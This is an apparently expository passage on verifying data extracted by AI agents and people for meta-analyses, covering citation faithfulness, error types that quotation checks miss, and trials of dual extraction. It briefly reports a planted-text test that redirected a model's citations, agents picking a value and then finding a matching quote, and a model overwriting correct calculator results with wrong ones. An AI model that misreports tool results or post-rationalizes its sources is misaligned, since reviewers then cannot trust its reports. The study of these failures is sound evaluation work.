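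An agent may produce a value first and then look for a passage that matches it, although people naturally assume that the quoted passage is where the agent found the value. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the answer, from a faithful one, which the answer depended on. For example, if a model takes a trial's result from its training data and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

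Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage for the same answer. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, five passages and a question, such as who played the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages provided.

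This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. When the researchers removed the added words, the model went back to its original citation. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. However, the test measures how often planted words can attract a citation, and unaltered documents contain no planted words. The models were also far smaller than those review teams now use.

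A value is faithful to its source if the quoted passage supports it, whether the agent found the passage before or after entering the value. If the report states that 10 of 30 people on placebo felt sick, the entry of 10 is faithful however the agent arrived at it. But an agent that starts from a number and searches for a match can find a passage where the same number refers to something else, and the quotation will look convincing. A quotation therefore shows a checker what to verify, but it doesn't reliably explain where an error came from.

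### Systems that can only quote

Some systems avoid invented quotations by not using a model to write the answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches about 114,000 papers on language technology and returns only passages copied from them. A small model with 150 million parameters marks the words relevant to a question, and ordinary software copies them. Every answer therefore passes the quotation check, except where the PDF conversion has damaged the text.

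This safeguard causes some evidence to be missed. The researchers paired questions with sections of papers and marked the words relevant to each question. Of the 100 pairs, 47 contained something relevant. The table compares their model with two larger models that they told to copy passages word for word.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim's own model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
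| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, told to select whole paragraphs | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The model with the highest F1 score missed more than half of the relevant words, and about a third of the words it selected were irrelevant. The larger models found more of the evidence but also selected much more irrelevant text. These figures are rough because the test was small and the researchers found it hard to decide which words were relevant. They marked a single sentence in one section of 4,700 characters and three quarters of the text in another.

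A purely extractive system can't supply values that require calculation or judgment. It returns the passage, and a person or another program still has to turn it into an entry. Copying a passage also doesn't guarantee that it answers the question.

Reviewers can get much of the benefit without these limits by numbering the sentences in a report. The agent returns a value with the numbers of the supporting sentences, and the software copies those sentences from the report. LongCite, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues mention, cites evidence this way. The agent can still choose the wrong sentence, but it can't change a 10 to a 12 in the quoted text.

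## Errors that a quotation check cannot catch

An entry can quote a genuine passage, contain a number from that passage and still be wrong, usually because the number belongs to a different group, outcome or time point. Xie and colleagues had their software reject any result containing a number without a valid link to a location in the source. By their figures, the agent had produced 209 complete results, each with all the numbers a meta-analysis needs for one outcome of one trial. The filter removed 10, of which 4 were correct. Of the remaining 199, 29 (15%) didn't match the reference standard. The filter tested only that each linked location existed and contained text, so checking that the number appeared there might have removed a few more.

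### Which check finds which error

A support check can find many of these errors, but only if the passage includes the words that define the number. For example, a table row that reads "12 6" could support almost any claim about those two numbers if the checker can't see the headings.

| Error | Quotation check | Support check | Other checks that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from another outcome or time point | Misses it | Finds it if the passage names the outcome and time | Row and column headings; the trial's registry entry |
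| Groups swapped | Misses it | Finds it if the passage names the groups | Column headings; the effect printed in the report |
| Standard error entered as a standard deviation | Misses it | Finds it if the passage includes the label, which may be in a footnote | The confidence interval; other trials that used the same scale |
| Wrong name for a statistic | Misses it | Finds it if the passage gives the right name | Recalculation from the underlying figures |
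| Zero entered for an unreported outcome | Finds it if a zero needs a quotation and the agent has none | Finds it if the agent quotes an irrelevant passage | A separate search for the outcome |
| Value left out | Misses it | Misses it | A separate search for the value |
| One trial counted twice | Misses it | Misses it | Registry numbers |
| Table damaged during conversion | Misses it if the software searches the damaged text | Misses it if the checker reads the damaged text | The original page; totals |
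| Mistake in the source | Misses it | Misses it | Totals; other reports of the same study |

A checker needs more than a page number, because a page of results may contain dozens of similar numbers. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested commercial extraction tools on business documents and counted an answer only if both the value and its location were correct. One tool had an F1 of 84.9% when it had to name the right page and 46.4% when it had to mark the exact words. A support checker therefore needs a table cell's row and column headings, which also help software match the cell, along with any footnote.

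### Numbers from the wrong outcome or time point

Xu and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of heart failure that recorded 482 cases in the treatment group of one trial. The correct number was 68, and 482 was the number of people who had stopped treatment because of toxicity. A quotation check would accept 482 because it appears in the trial report. A support checker would reject it if the quoted text included the label "withdrawals", but might accept it if the quoted text were only a row of figures.

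Software might catch this error in two other ways. If the review also collects withdrawals, the software can flag a number that appears under two outcomes of the same trial. It can also compare the share of people with heart failure across trials, since an entry seven times too high is likely to stand out. Neither flag proves an error, because two outcomes can have the same count and one trial can have sicker patients than the others.

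Wrong time points are harder to notice because the numbers look reasonable. Xie and colleagues give an example from SELECT2, a trial of a procedure that removes clots after large strokes. The review needed deaths within 90 days, but OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, entered deaths in hospital.

| | Clot removal | Medical treatment alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days (wanted) | 68 of 177 | 71 of 171 | 0.93 |
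| Deaths in hospital (entered) | 42 of 178 | 44 of 174 | 0.93 |

The risk ratio happens to be the same to two decimal places, so a reviewer who checked only the effect would miss the error. But the entry gives the risk of death after clot removal as 24% instead of 38%. It also reduces the trial's weight in a meta-analysis from about 58 to 28, because the estimate is based on fewer deaths.

Similar errors occur in chemistry. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) examines an agent that extracted data on compounds that make cells destroy particular proteins. In one paper, the agent assigned a time of 6–9 hours from one experiment to another that had lasted 12 hours. In a second case, it correctly copied the percentage of a protein destroyed at a single dose but entered it as the maximum the compound could achieve at any dose.

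Xie and colleagues reduce such errors by separating two tasks. The model first records each result with the comparison, population, outcome and time point given in the report. It then decides whether that result matches the one needed for the review, and can mark the match "unresolved". When the researchers removed the written rules for these tasks, the F1 for complete results fell from 86.3% to 81.6%. Those rules also restrict which sources the model may use, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

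Rereading the source can also help. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* describes a cancer trial for which Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a single pass, returned wrong values for some subgroups and missed another. The full system, which uses the same model but rereads the PDF, got the whole table right. Its tables can have separate columns for the treatment group, analysis population and subgroup, which makes it less likely that a number goes unlabelled. This is one trial chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often rereading works.

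### Swapped groups

Another trial in Xu and colleagues' study had 55 people on a drug combination and 53 on a single drug. A meta-analysis of weakened heart function swapped the two group sizes. Because the groups are so similar in size, this changes the risk ratio by a factor of only $(55/53)^2$, or about 8%. Swapping the numbers of events as well causes a much larger error because it inverts the risk ratio.

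Suppose that 12 of the 55 people on the combination had weakened heart function, compared with 6 of the 53 on the single drug (these counts are invented). The risk ratio is

$$RR = \frac{12/55}{6/53} = 1.93$$

With the two groups swapped, it becomes

$$RR = \frac{6/53}{12/55} = 0.52$$

and a treatment that nearly doubles the risk appears to halve it. The next table compares this with swapping only part of the data.

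| Entry | Combination | Single drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 of 55 (21.8%) | 6 of 53 (11.3%) | 1.93 |
| Group sizes swapped | 12 of 53 (22.6%) | 6 of 55 (10.9%) | 2.08 |
| Events swapped | 6 of 55 (10.9%) | 12 of 53 (22.6%) | 0.48 |
| Whole groups swapped | 6 of 53 (11.3%) | 12 of 55 (21.8%) | 0.52 |

Every row has 18 events among 108 people, so checking the totals finds none of these errors. If the report prints percentages to one decimal place, software can recalculate them and catch the two partial swaps, but not the complete swap, because 11.3% and 21.8% both appear in the report.

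The column headings would show whether the two groups were swapped. If they are missing or unclear, software can compare the risk ratio it calculates with the one printed in the report. A result of 0.52 where the report has 1.93 strongly suggests a swap, because each number is 1 divided by the other. The printed ratio could also come from dividing the risks the other way round, so a person should check before changing anything.

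Pooling gives only limited protection against this error. Five trials with the correct counts would give a pooled risk ratio of 1.93, with a confidence interval of 1.29 to 2.89. If the groups are swapped in one trial, the pooled ratio falls to 1.48 and the interval becomes 0.99 to 2.22, which includes no effect. The swap reverses the trial's effect but doesn't change its standard error, so the trial keeps its full weight in the pooled estimate.

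People also overlook swaps. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that cross-checking by pairs of students didn't reduce mismatching errors.

### How a relative difference became a risk difference

Researchers who study extraction errors have mislabelled numbers too. Buscemi and colleagues (2006) compared single extraction plus verification with independent dual extraction and reported a relative difference of 21.7% in errors, in favour of dual extraction. Mathes and colleagues repeat the 21.7% in the text of their review but call it a risk difference. They copied the number exactly, so searching for it in the original would not reveal the wrong label.

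The underlying error rates show which label is right. Zhu and colleagues give them as 17.7% for single extraction plus verification and 14.5% for dual extraction. The risk difference is one rate minus the other:

$$17.7\% - 14.5\% = 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The relative difference divides this by the rate for dual extraction:

$$\frac{17.7-14.5}{14.5} = 22\%$$

Because the two rates are rounded, the true relative difference could be between 21.3% and 22.8%, which includes the reported 21.7%. The wrong label makes dual extraction look much more useful than it was. A risk difference of 21.7 points would mean dual extraction prevented about one error in every 5 items, but it actually prevented about one in every 31.

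Mathes and colleagues' text mistakenly calls the figure a risk difference, while a note under their table defines "RD" as relative difference. The abbreviation may have caused the mistake, because it often stands for risk difference. An agent that took the figure from the text would pass both a quotation check and a support check, because the sentence does call it a risk difference.

A reader could have found the problem with arithmetic, even without the original study. Mathes and colleagues also give differences of 52.9% for inaccurate entries and 6.6% for omissions. If every error is either an inaccurate entry or an omission, risk differences for the two would have to add up to the total of 21.7%, but these figures add up to 59.5%. Relative differences don't sum to the total. The total relative difference is a weighted average of the two, and 21.7% lies between 6.6% and 52.9%.

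The p-values have problems too. The table lists 0.308 for omissions, but the text lists it for inaccurate entries, so one of the two is probably in the wrong place. For the difference in time, the table lists 0.03, but Buscemi and colleagues reported 0.003. A quotation check could have caught that error because the digits changed.

### How well models keep related facts together

Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, measured how accuracy changes as a model has to connect more facts. They used 52 papers from five fields: hotel energy use; body measurements and eyesight; plants under environmental stress; carbon storage and biodiversity; and compassion and burnout. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, neither of which could use tools or run code.

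The simplest queries were for one fact, such as the country of a study. Harder queries were for linked facts. The hardest of these covered two variables, their roles as predictor and outcome, the statistical method, any special conditions and the size of the effect. A third kind required a calculation, such as the average number of participants. An answer counted as correct only if every part matched the same entry from the same paper. The table shows F1 scores when the models received one paper at a time and when they received all the papers in a field together.

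| What the query asked for | Qwen3-VL, one paper | GPT-5.2, one paper | Qwen3-VL, all papers | GPT-5.2, all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact about the study | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Linked facts about the study | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Calculations from sample sizes | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| One fact about the analysis | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Linked facts about the analysis | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
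| Counts and filters applied to the analysis | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Scores usually fell by half or more when the models had to link facts. Averaged over both models and both ways of supplying the papers, F1 was 0.44 for listing a paper's variables, 0.37 for listing its predictors, 0.26 for pairing predictors with outcomes, 0.21 with the statistical method added, and zero for the complete record.

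Tan and D'Souza then examined the wrong answers:

- **Reversed roles.** Of 4,430 wrong answers to the queries about pairs of variables, 688 (15.5%) had the predictor and outcome exactly reversed. This wouldn't change a correlation coefficient, which is the same in both directions, but it can change the meaning of a regression result.
- **Numbers and methods from another analysis.** Of 2,403 wrong answers to the two most demanding queries, 518 (21.6%) named a real pair of variables but attached an unrelated method, effect size or condition. This happened most in papers that used the same variables in several analyses.
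- **Missing results.** Recall on the hardest query was 0.45 for papers with one to five results and 0.32 for papers with more than 30.

Small errors also grew when the models combined studies. On one measure, the models extracted sample sizes with an F1 of 0.66, but correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants only 20% of the time. They got the mean sample size wrong in over 60% of cases, because omitting one study is enough to change the mean.

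The drop in scores from simple to linked facts is more informative than the scores themselves. One person created the reference standard, and nobody checked it independently. Tan and D'Souza report both an F1 of zero and a recall of 0.32 to 0.45 for the complete record. If both figures used the same matching rule, there would have to be hundreds of wrong records for every right one, far more than they counted, so they probably used a looser rule for recall. They give the combined length of about ten papers as 20,000 tokens, which is too short for ten full articles. Either the figure is missing a zero or the conversion lost most of the text, and that loss would lower the scores.

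A newer model does far better on a comparable task with clearer instructions. Xie and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on finding the results for specified comparisons, outcomes and time points in medical trials. A result counted as correct only if all four numbers were right for a yes-or-no outcome, or all six for an outcome measured on a scale. Their workflow got 170 of 195 reported results right, and a general-purpose coding agent using the same model got 165. The models in the earlier test had the harder task of listing every association in a paper, so the gap doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

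Linking a number to the wrong details is still a major source of error, though. More than half of the errors that Kosuri and colleagues attributed to newer models were of this kind. Sixty of these errors came mostly from using the wrong group, table or time point. Another 49 involved the wrong set of participants or a neighbouring column, and 37 were mainly wrong denominators or text from the wrong part of the paper. The other 14 came mostly from copying one group's treatment details to another.

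### Standard errors and impossible values

A table may print a mean as "32.1 (1.02)" and explain only in a footnote that the number in brackets is a standard error. An agent that enters 1.02 as the standard deviation has copied the number correctly, and a support checker who sees only that cell can't tell that the entry is wrong.

The confidence interval can reveal the mistake. In the earlier example of 25 people, the interval ran from 30.0 to 34.2, so each limit was 2.1 from the mean. Dividing 2.1 by the $t$ value of 2.064 gives the standard error, 1.02. If the entered standard deviation matches this result, the agent has almost certainly entered the standard error instead. If there is no interval, software can compare the entry with standard deviations from other trials that used the same questionnaire. The correct standard deviation here is 5.09, so 1.02 would probably look much too small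 beside the others.

The opposite mistake is to treat a standard deviation as a standard error and multiply it by $\sqrt{n}$. On a scale with fixed ends, this can produce an impossible value. If scores run from $a$ to $b$ and the mean of $n$ scores is $m$, then

$$SD \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}(b-m)(m-a)}$$

For 25 people with a mean of 32.1 on a scale from 0 to 50, the standard deviation can be at most 24.5. If 5.09 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be 5.09 × √25, or 25.45, which no set of scores could produce.

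Software can also easily check every entry against simpler limits. The number of people with an event can't exceed the size of the group, and a mean can't lie outside the range of its scale. But a number from the wrong group or time point will usually pass these checks.

### Missing values, assumed zeros and duplicate trials

Xu and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that recorded zero severe infections in both groups of a trial. The trial had reported no outcome that fitted the meta-analysis's definition, so the correct entry was "not reported". Requiring a non-empty quotation for every zero would catch this. The mistake may pull the result towards no effect, depending on the statistical method, but many standard methods leave out a trial with no events in either group.

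Totals can sometimes expose an invented number. The heart failure meta-analysis that contained the 482 also recorded 9 and 17 cases in the two groups of another trial. That trial didn't report heart failure separately and gave only a total of 14 cardiac events for both groups. Since heart failure is one kind of cardiac event, the two groups can't have had 26 cases of it.

A quotation check cannot catch omissions because it examines only the results that a system returned. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the Manalyzer system returned 64 complete results, 63 of them correct, but missed the other 132 results in the reference standard. Someone who checked only the returned results would conclude that Manalyzer was almost perfect.

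Blank entries can therefore deserve more attention than completed ones. In the invented example used earlier to define sensitivity, the agent filled in 71 items and got 5 wrong. It marked 29 as "not reported", but 10 of those were in the source. Checking the 29 blanks would find twice as many errors as checking the 71 values.

A separate search works best if it looks for passages instead of asking the agent for the value again, because asking again can lead the agent to fill in items that should stay empty. Software can search the article, its supplements and the registry entry for the outcome's name and synonyms, then show any matches to a person. For diarrhoea, it might also search for "loose stools" and "gastrointestinal". Xu and colleagues found a meta-analysis of diarrhoea that had left out a trial's data even though the trial reported that outcome.

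For large tables, the search should also include a row count. In the study of protein-destroying compounds, the agent missed 29 records for one class of compound, 24 from a single paper. Most of those 24 were missing because the agent had skipped five compounds. A list of all the compounds named in the paper would have shown that these were missing.

Kosuri and colleagues build such a list into the extraction. Their system first identifies the rows of a table, for example by drug and dose, and then fills in each row separately. This is a sensible precaution, but their test doesn't show that it improves accuracy. The full system's average F1 on tables was 0.027 higher than a single prompt's for one subject, 0.036 lower for another and almost the same for the other two.

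A quotation check cannot catch a trial counted twice, because every individual entry can be correct. One meta-analysis in Xu and colleagues' study included two papers on severe rash as separate trials, although both described the same trial, registered as NCT01927419. The duplicate gives that trial extra weight and makes the pooled result look more certain than it is.

Software can find duplicates by comparing registry numbers. If a paper doesn't give a registry number, reviewers can compare the hospitals, recruitment dates, drug doses and group sizes. Xie and colleagues' workflow groups the reports of each study before extraction. In their test, it recovered 27 of 29 additional reports, while the other systems recovered between 5 and 24. Grouping by paper alone isn't enough, because one paper can also describe several trials.

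### Damaged tables and mistakes in the source

Converting a PDF to text can move a number into the wrong column without changing it. Suppose a table row for rash has a dash under the combination and a 4 under the single drug. If the software drops the dash, the row becomes "Rash 4", with the 4 in the combination's column. The agent then enters four cases of rash for the combination, and its quotation matches the converted text exactly.

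Searching the same text the agent read avoids false alarms but misses this kind of damage. For tables, a mismatch between two programs' versions of a page, like those Acharya and colleagues encountered, can be a useful reason to look at the original. Software can also check that each row has as many cells as there are headings. If a table prints column totals, software can compare them with the sums of the extracted numbers. Row totals won't reveal a number that has moved sideways, because the row's sum stays the same.

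Some mistakes are in the source paper itself. Tan and D'Souza write that models scored higher in all five fields when given one paper at a time than when given all the papers together. But in their table, GPT-5.2's average in agricultural science was 0.23 with one paper at a time and 0.27 with all of them together, and in earth and environmental science it was 0.24 both ways. An agent could quote the sentence accurately and enter a conclusion that the paper's results contradict.

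Reviewers shouldn't let an agent silently correct mistakes in a paper. The agent can record the value as printed, note the conflicting figure and quote both passages. A reviewer can then look for a correction notice, compare other reports of the study or ask its authors. If the analysis uses a corrected value, the table should show where it came from.

### Handling false alarms

Strict checks also reject correct entries. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from satellite test records. The system checks quotations, tests whether numbers and units agree with them, and, for one item, tests whether the quoted headings appear in the right order. Its strictest checks removed 61 values, 53 of which were correct. Having a person review those values instead would have added only 61 manual checks.

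Comparisons with trial registries can also raise false alarms. A registry entry may include results from a later date than the article, or count only people who took at least one dose. A difference from the registry is a reason to check which people and which period each number covers. Some trials can't be checked this way, and Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain the original data for 318 of the trials in their study.

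The software should run these checks after the agent has finished, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the results. In one test by Xie and colleagues, a model used a calculator eight times while judging how certain a body of evidence was. The calculator gave the right answer every time, but the model replaced four of those answers with wrong ones in its final output.

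## Which human verification designs reduce error

A second person removes some extraction errors, but in the three trials that measured this, between 14% and 22% of items were still wrong after two people had worked on them. Review teams mostly use one of two designs. In single extraction plus verification, one person fills in the form and another checks the entries against the article. In independent dual extraction, two people each fill in a form without seeing the other's entries, then compare the forms and settle their differences.

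Buscemi and colleagues (2006) ran the first trial. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) reports the second, which also tested the Data Abstraction Assistant, software that links each entry to its place in the article. Zhu and colleagues ran the third, in which students extracted data individually and then cross-checked the data in pairs.

| Trial | Design | Items wrong | Time |
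|---|---|---|---|
| Buscemi and colleagues | Single extraction plus verification | 17.7% | |
| | Independent dual extraction | 14.5% | 49 minutes longer per article |
| Data Abstraction Assistant | Single extraction plus verification | 16% | |
| | The same, with links to the article | 17% | 20 minutes longer per article |
| | Independent dual extraction | 15% | About 66 minutes longer per article |
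| Zhu and colleagues | Each student alone | 35.2% | 80 minutes for ten articles |
| | After cross-checking in pairs | 22.4% | 27 minutes more for ten articles |

Independent dual extraction left 1 to 3 fewer errors per 100 items than verification did, and took roughly an hour longer per article. The students' trial showed a much larger improvement, but nobody had checked the comparison group's work.

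### The first trial

Buscemi and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to be extractors or verifiers and didn't tell them what the study was testing. Only four people took part. According to Mathes and colleagues, the reviewers worked on 30 trials from six meta-analyses, and the reference standard was a further extraction by one reviewer, which an experienced statistician checked.

The difference of 3.2 percentage points, which Buscemi and colleagues reported as a relative difference of 21.7%, was statistically significant (p = 0.019) but had little effect on the results. Neither design gave a pooled estimate significantly different from the reference in any of the six meta-analyses.

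Single extraction plus verification took 36.1% less time. If that percentage is relative to the slower design's time, single extraction plus verification took about 87 minutes per article and the other design took about 136.

Mathes and colleagues' report that the two designs agreed on 28% of entries is hard to believe. If two entries for an item differ, at least one is wrong, so with error rates of 17.7% and 14.5% the designs could disagree on at most 32.2% of items. They must have agreed on at least 67.8%, unless the researchers accepted differently worded answers as correct without counting them as agreement. The 28% would make sense as the rate of disagreement.

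### Links to the article did not lower error

The second trial, described in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Li, 2025), was much larger, with 52 people working in 26 pairs. One member of each pair had published at least three systematic reviews and the other had published fewer. Each pair extracted data from six articles, two under each design, in random order. The articles covered topics such as preventing falls and treating depression, and the forms had a median of 121 items.

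In both kinds of verification, the less experienced person filled in the form and the more experienced one checked it. The checker could change an entry or discuss it with the extractor. With the Data Abstraction Assistant, the article appeared beside the form, and the extractor flagged the passage supporting each entry so the checker could go straight to it. Two experienced reviewers prepared an answer key, and any difference from it, including an item left empty, counted as an error.

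The error rate was 17% when checkers had links and 16% when they did not (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.17). Starting from 16%, that interval corresponds to error rates between 15.9% and 18.2%, so the links lowered the error rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point and may have raised it by about two points. Verification with links was clearly, though only slightly, worse than independent dual extraction (odds ratio 1.12, interval 1.03 to 1.22).

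The kinds of mistake people made probably explain much of this. In *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, E (the first author's full surname), Saldanha and colleagues analysed the forms from the independent design, where both people had extracted the data alone. For outcomes and results, they report 45% omissions and 5% incorrect entries. These figures don't add up to 100%, so they are presumably shares of the items and not of the errors. If so, half of the outcome items had errors, and nine tenths of those errors were omissions.

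An extractor who overlooks a result doesn't flag it. If a checker had examined every flagged outcome and corrected every mistake, the error rate for outcomes would have fallen only from 50% to 45%. Finding the remaining errors requires reading the parts of the article that the extractor didn't flag, and a checker who can jump from flag to flag has less reason to read them.

Links may also make some wrong entries more convincing. If the extractor took a number from the wrong row of a table, the link leads to a row that contains that number. A checker without a link has to find the right row first and may notice that it holds a different number. The trial didn't test either explanation, and unfamiliar software could also have distracted people. People placed the links in the trial, and checkers used them to review other people's work, so the trial gives only indirect evidence about quotations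 from an extraction agent.

The links also provide an audit trail, so a later reader can see where an entry came from without searching the whole article. This is useful even if the links don't make the first check more accurate.

It is less clear whether the software saves time. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues reported earlier results from the same trial in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*. Verification took about 90 minutes per article with or without links, compared with 142 minutes for independent dual extraction, so the time saved came from having one extractor instead of two. In the final results, verification took 20 minutes longer with links than without them.

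Based on those final results, using independent extraction for 20 articles of 121 items each would prevent about 24 errors, a reduction of one percentage point, but would take an extra 22 hours.

### Students cross-checking in pairs

Zhu and colleagues recruited 100 postgraduate students in medicine and health sciences at three centres in China. Each student was to extract data from 10 trials that reported diarrhoea in people taking the antibiotic amoxicillin and 10 that reported infections after two kinds of surgery for broken wrists. For each trial, they entered the number of events and the total number of participants in each of the two groups. Then 86 of the students formed 43 random pairs, compared their entries, marked the disagreements and discussed them until they agreed.

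The researchers had checked the reference data four times. They accepted numbers from either the intention-to-treat or the per-protocol analysis, even when a student mixed the two. They had also chosen meta-analyses in which they had earlier found no extraction errors, so other reviewers had extracted all these trials correctly. The students still got more than a third of the numbers wrong when working alone. Most were reading in a second language, which probably contributed.

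The share of trials with at least one error fell after cross-checking, from 64.7% to 44.9% for the antibiotic and from 59.9% to 39.5% for surgery. This is a before-and-after comparison, because every pair cross-checked and the study's random assignment only decided which set of articles a student extracted first. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same articles twice, which a student could have done alone. A control group that spent 27 minutes rechecking its own entries would have shown how much the partner added.

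The researchers later divided the errors by type. Numerical errors fell from 52.1% to 29.5% of trials. Mismatching errors (swapped groups) rose from 10.2% to 12.7%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students focused on whether the numbers were right and paid less attention to which group each number belonged to.

That explanation is incomplete. If one student swaps the groups and the partner doesn't, their forms disagree and the pair should notice. A swap can go uncorrected only if both students made it or the pair settled on the wrong version. Either could happen with a confusing article, and two such articles among the 20 would produce a rate of about 10%.

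The way errors were counted may also have hidden some progress. The shares for numerical errors, mismatching errors and no error add up to 100%, so each trial was counted in only one category. If a trial had both kinds of error and the pair corrected the number but not the groups, it might have moved from "numerical" to "mismatching". The researchers chose this breakdown after their own trial, so it is a reason to test how well pairs catch swapped groups, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

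The trial's 2023 preprint lists Yi Zhu as first author, but the January 2025 journal version lists Lijun Tang, so anyone collecting evidence on dual extraction could easily count the trial twice.

### Which errors survive

Suppose an extractor working alone gets a share $e$ of the items wrong, and a verifier notices and corrects a share $d$ of those errors. The share of items still wrong is

$$R_{\text{verification}} = e(1-d)$$

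The verifier can also change a correct entry to a wrong one, which would add to this.

With independent dual extraction, both people may enter the same wrong value. Their forms then agree, and nobody looks at the item again. They may also disagree and settle on the wrong answer. If $s$ is the share of items where both make the same error, and $w$ is the share of disagreements that they settle wrongly, then

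$$R_{\text{dual}} = s + 2w(e-s)$$

$2(e-s)$ is the share of items where one person is right and the other wrong. The formula assumes both people have the same error rate, and it leaves out items both get wrong in different ways.

If each person makes errors on 20% of items, a verifier who catches 60% of the first person's errors leaves 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%, of items wrong. Two independent extractors also leave 8% wrong if they make the same error on 5% of items, each err alone on another 15%, and settle a tenth of their disagreements wrongly (5% + 0.10 × 2 × 15%). The table shows the results under other conditions.

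| Conditions | Errors left per 100 items, verification | Errors left per 100 items, dual extraction |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 8 |
| The verifier catches 80% of errors | 4 | 8 |
| The extractors share only 1 error per 100 items | 8 | 4.8 |
| The articles are confusing: the verifier catches 30% and the extractors share 12 errors per 100 items | 14 | 13.6 |

The last row looks most like the trials. Confusing articles weaken both designs, because a passage that misleads one careful reader is likely to mislead a verifier or second extractor too.

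The Data Abstraction Assistant trial provides rough values for the formulas. E and colleagues put the error rate at 21% for less experienced people extracting alone. After a more experienced person verified such entries without the help of links, 16% of items were wrong, so verification removed only about a quarter of the errors.

The independent extractors had an average error rate of about 20% before they settled their disagreements and 15% afterward. If they settled every disagreement correctly, both must have been wrong on 15 of every 100 items. If they settled a quarter of their disagreements wrongly, both were wrong on 10, which is half of each person's errors. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 4 items in 100, and they would have had to settle more than a third of their disagreements wrongly to end up at 15%.

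The second possibility is less likely given Cochrane's guidance, in which Li and colleagues say that most disagreements come from one extractor's mistake and are easy to resolve. If so, most of the errors that remained must be ones that both extractors made.

Two extractors are particularly likely to make the same error when that error is an omission. If they both misread a table, they will often write down different wrong numbers, but if they both overlook a result, they leave the same item empty and their forms match. If each extractor omits 45% of outcome items, both will omit the same item about 20% of the time, even if their oversights are unrelated. Comparing forms can't find these omissions, so at least one extractor needs to search the article and its supplements again for missing results.

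Zhu and colleagues propose triple extraction to remove more errors. A third person would help if the errors were mostly individual slips. If each person independently made errors on 20% of items, all three would be wrong on fewer than 1 item in 100. But if the definition of an outcome is vague, or a table is badly labelled, the third extractor may well make the same mistake as the other two. Clarifying the definition would then take less work and be more effective.

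Li and colleagues recommend pairing people from different disciplines, such as a methodologist and a subject specialist. This could reduce shared errors, because a statistician is less likely to mistake a standard error for a standard deviation and a doctor is less likely to confuse two similar diagnoses. None of the three trials tested such pairs.

Li and colleagues also advise teams to keep the original entries as well as the agreed ones, so they can see which items cause the most disagreement and need clearer instructions.

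### Whether experience helps

Studies of experience seem to contradict each other. Horton and colleagues (2010), whose results Mathes and colleagues summarise, compared people with minimal, moderate and substantial experience. They classified experience by data extraction, by work on systematic reviews, and by a combination of the two. Under each classification, the median error rate for every group was between 24% and 28%, with no significant differences. The least experienced people took about 200 minutes and the most experienced about 150 to 175.

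Mathes and colleagues seem to have combined two of these classifications. In their text, the error rates for overall experience come from one block of their table and the times come from another. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because the error rates are similar in every block.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that students with previous experience got 28.9% of the numbers wrong before cross-checking, compared with 39.1% for those without (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.48 to 0.83). Experienced students still had an advantage after cross-checking.

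E and colleagues' results help reconcile the two. Overall, more experienced people had an error rate of 19% and less experienced people 21%, which resembles Horton's result. The difference between the groups depended on the kind of item.

| Kind of item | Odds ratio for an error, more experienced against less experienced | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and results | 0.53 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
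| Study design | 0.83 | 0.64 to 1.09 |
| Participants' characteristics at the start | 1.42 | 0.97 to 2.06 |

Experience helped with outcomes, which were the only items in Zhu and colleagues' trial. It had no clear benefit for the other items, and experienced people may even have been more careless with participants' characteristics. These differences can't be seen in an average over the whole form. Zhu and colleagues also compared people who had some experience with people who had none, and people may learn more from their first few reviews than from the next twenty.

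E and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the same error rates and odds ratios. They wrote in their conference abstract that experience "does matter", but concluded in the journal version that it matters little. Both conclusions are defensible, since the first emphasises outcomes and the second the whole form, but outcomes are what matter for a meta-analysis.

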